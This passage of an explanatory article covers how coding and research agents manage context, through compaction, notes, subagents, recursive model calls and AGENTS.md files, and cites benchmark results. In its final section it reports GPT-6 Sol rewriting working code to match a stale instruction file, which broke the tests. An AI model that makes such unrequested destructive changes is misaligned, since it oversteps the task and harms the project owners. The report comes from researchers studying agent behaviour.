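Belcak and colleagues tested how often an agent can compact its conversation without harm. When the conversation reached a set length, the model summarised it, and a new conversation began with the original task and the summary. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and the total cost at list prices.

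| Context limit | Opus 4.5 solved | Cost | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None set | 70.0% | $420 | 84.4% | $168 |
| 48,000 | 73.6% | $380 | 88.8% | $186 |
| 32,000 | 72.0% | $360 | 85.0% | $184 |
| 24,000 | 74.8% | $296 | 85.0% | $189 |
| 16,000 | 68.8% | $313 | 84.6% | $203 |

Accuracy barely fell even at 16,000 tokens. In a more extreme version, the agent compacted its context after every action, so the context typically peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 still solved 70.2% and Sol 82.4%.

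These results are less surprising given that most of the runs were short. Without a limit, the median run reached 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for Sol, so a typical run with a 48,000-token limit never compacted. Compaction therefore probably did not cause all of Sol's 4.4-point gain, and some of it could be chance.

The paper's claim that compaction makes long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper is based on estimates of what providers could charge if they passed on the savings from serving shorter contexts. At the prices customers pay now, compaction made Opus cheaper on SWE-bench but Sol more expensive, because Sol wrote more and could reuse less stored text.

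The finding does not hold for every task or model. On FRAMES, whose questions combine facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles, both models lost accuracy at every limit, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Qwen 3 Coder Next, a weaker open model, fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench with the 16,000-token limit, mostly because its long-winded work left too little room between compactions.

Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries worked poorly because they treat all facts as equally important and overemphasise whatever the record repeats. The best summaries contained a nearly exact copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, and whatever the remaining work needed, such as a plan and a list of conditions for finishing. The software also repeated the original task after every compaction, so a rule in that task couldn't disappear. The tests therefore don't contradict the evidence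 that compaction can delete a user's rules, especially ones added mid-session.

### Notes and searchable history

An agent loses more information each time it summarises an earlier summary. To avoid this, it can write notes to a file outside its context and read them back later. Anthropic describes a Claude model that played Pokémon for thousands of steps this way, keeping tallies, maps and notes on which attacks worked.

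OpenAI introduced a fuller version in Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search the earlier windows for details its notes left out, such as a test result or a requirement. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI did not publish figures on how much it helped. The closest available figure comes from Anthropic's card-game test, in which notes helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as they helped the older Opus 4.8.

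This arrangement keeps all the earlier text, but the model will search it only if something indicates that information is missing. If the manager's rule about approval appears only in an old window and the agent's notes say "send the replies", the agent has no reason to look for the rule. Notes can also preserve a mistake. If Gemini had written "find the tea" in a file, it would have started each new window with the same wrong goal.

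### Subagents

A developer can also have a lead agent assign parts of the work to subagents, each with its own context. A subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens, but according to Anthropic it often returns a report of only 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps the irrelevant pages it read out of the lead agent's context.

*Context Engineering*, an online guide for developers, cites a 90.2% improvement over a single agent for Anthropic's multi-agent research system. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it is hard to interpret without the two scores being compared. Part of the gain may also come from extra computation, since several agents together can read and write much more than one.

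The lead agent loses whatever a subagent considers unimportant. Suppose three subagents each read a hundred pages of the contract and report what they find about notice periods. The first reports thirty days. The third reads "in clause 14.2, for 'thirty' substitute 'ninety'" and may leave it out, because it has never seen clause 14.2 and the amendment doesn't mention notice. The combined answer is then wrong, even though each subagent did its job reasonably. Subagents may also make incompatible choices when they write parts of one program, whereas searching for sources is easier to divide among them. The same guide reports a caution from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, that subagents should avoid making decisions of their own.

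### A model that calls itself

With ordinary subagents, the lead agent has to write out each assignment, which limits it to a handful. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model write a program that creates the assignments. The method works like this:

1. The software stores the whole input as a variable in a programming environment.
2. The model sees only a description of the input, such as its length and first few words.
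3. The model writes code that inspects or divides the input. The code can also call a model on any piece and store the reply in another variable.
4. The software runs the code and shows the model the beginning of whatever it printed.
5. The model writes more code, and the cycle repeats until it stores a final answer.

For the contract, the model might write something like this:

```
found = []
for part in split(contract, pages=10):
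    found.append(ask_model(
        "List every passage that sets, changes or defines "
        "a period of days, with its clause number.", part))
answer = ask_model("What notice must the customer give?", found)
```

Thirty calls then cover the whole file, each reading at most about 7,000 tokens of it. The wording of the request matters, because a request for passages about "notice" would miss the amendment, as the subagent did.

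Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces of the input. CodeQA has questions about collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and answer a question about the totals. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to identify the pairs of entries that meet some condition.

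| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length (tokens) | 23K–4.2M | 6M–11M | 131K | 32K |
| Whole input in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, code only | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
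| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The scores in the first two columns mostly reflect whether the input fits in the model's window. No BrowseComp-Plus input fits in GPT-5's window, so the plain model scored zero. An ordinary coding agent with the input in a file did slightly better there than the recursive method with one level of calls. On those tasks, therefore, moving the text out of the prompt matters most, and calling the model on pieces of it adds little.

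On the other two tests the input does fit, and the recursive method still did better than the plain model. The difference was largest on OOLONG-Pairs, though that test has only 20 questions. Writing code without the recursive calls scored 43.9 there, and adding the calls raised the score to 58.0. A program can check every pair and build a very long answer in a variable, while a plain model has to write the whole list itself. On OOLONG, keyword search scored six points lower than giving the model the whole input. A lower score is expected when nearly every line counts, but with only 50 tasks the difference could be chance. The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, wrote the summaries.

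The recursive method cost an average of 43 cents per OOLONG question, compared with 14 cents for the plain model. A few runs that went badly cost far more than the rest. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reproduced the method with two open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on complex tasks but lowered accuracy on a simple needle test. Adding a second level made results worse and took as long as 344.5 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the plain model. Zhang and colleagues also found that deeper levels hurt the open model Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG, which they attribute to its frequent programming errors. Deep recursion seems to help only when the model writes reliable code.

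### Does anyone need a long context?

Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts are unnecessary even for tasks that people think of as long. They argue that a long input can go into a file for the agent to search, which turns the problem into a long task, and that a long task can run on summaries. They consider the objection that summaries lose information. For example, if an agent tosses a coin many times and must later report one particular toss, a summary of limited size will eventually drop some results. They answer that the agent can keep a complete record outside the context and search it when needed.

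That reply works for the coin, because the agent knows which toss to look up. It works less well when the parts of a text can't be judged separately. Suppose the manager asks whether any two clauses of the contract contradict each other. No search term describes the answer, and each clause may look normal until the reader has seen the other one. If the contract has 300 clauses, there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. Sending each pair to a model in a separate call would take about 60 million tokens, or $600 at Astra's list price, while one prompt with the whole contract costs $2. Checking for contradictions that involve three clauses would take about 4.5 million calls. The agent could summarise each clause first and compare the summaries, but a summary might leave out the word that causes the conflict.

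OOLONG-Pairs is about pairs, but it is not a case of this kind, because a model can classify each entry without looking at the others and a program can then combine the labels. FRAMES comes closest of the tests in the November study, since a fact in one article may matter only because of another article. It was also the only test where compaction lowered both models' scores at every setting. However, the losses were small, and an agent can usually follow a chain of facts one search at a time.

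A long context gives the model a chance to notice a contradiction, but the model may still miss it. On GraphWalks, strong models of 2026 still lost accuracy when they had to follow several links through a million tokens. Belcak and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule out tasks that benefit from long contexts. A sensible test would be to plant contradictions in real contracts and compare one full reading with the best selective method at the same cost.

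### Does more guidance help?

Coding agents provide a good test of whether adding text to the context helps, because many projects include a file written for them, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent loads this file at the start of every session, and it typically describes the project's structure, commands and conventions. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an AGENTS.md or similar file. The agents' success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' file than with no file, and 2 points lower with a model-generated file. Neither difference is statistically significant. The agents did better with the developers' files than with the generated ones, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.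 Both kinds of file raised the cost of running the agents by roughly a fifth.

The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. Most of the generated files described the project's structure, but these descriptions didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner, presumably because agents can list the folders themselves.

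In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found instead that Codex finished faster and wrote less when it had an AGENTS.md file. Across 124 small code changes, its median time was 70 seconds with the file and 99 without, and it wrote about 17% fewer tokens with the file. The median total number of tokens, including those it read, hardly changed. They used only one agent, limited the changes to 100 lines, and didn't test whether the code was correct.

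Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks each and found that context files had no clear effect on correctness. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The sample was too small to reliably detect even a 30-point difference. Khatri also examined runs that nearly succeeded and found that the agents had generally failed because of poor design or faulty code, which a description of the project would not have fixed.

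One line in one file, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, does seem to have helped. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, though this comes from only five tasks. An agent can see the folder structure in a second, but it has to spend 20 minutes running the tests to learn how slow they are. The same reasoning supports the advice of Gloaguen and colleagues to include only what the project doesn't already make clear. The file's arrangement seems to matter less. McMillan, cited in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), found little difference between formats, lengths and positions, but saw agents follow the rules less as sessions went on.

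Outdated guidance can also do harm. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude flagged the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. GPT-6 Sol rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

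Xu and Wu attribute this to models learning in training to rank instructions above tool results. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as a tool result, so the agent follows the file. They then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the file and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed.

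In all of these projects, the file was wrong and the code was right. In real projects the code is sometimes the one out of date, for example when a team decides to change a convention and updates the file first. The same sentence would then make agents copy the code that the team wants to replace. The reports of disagreements would at least alert the team, which could then correct whichever source was out of date.
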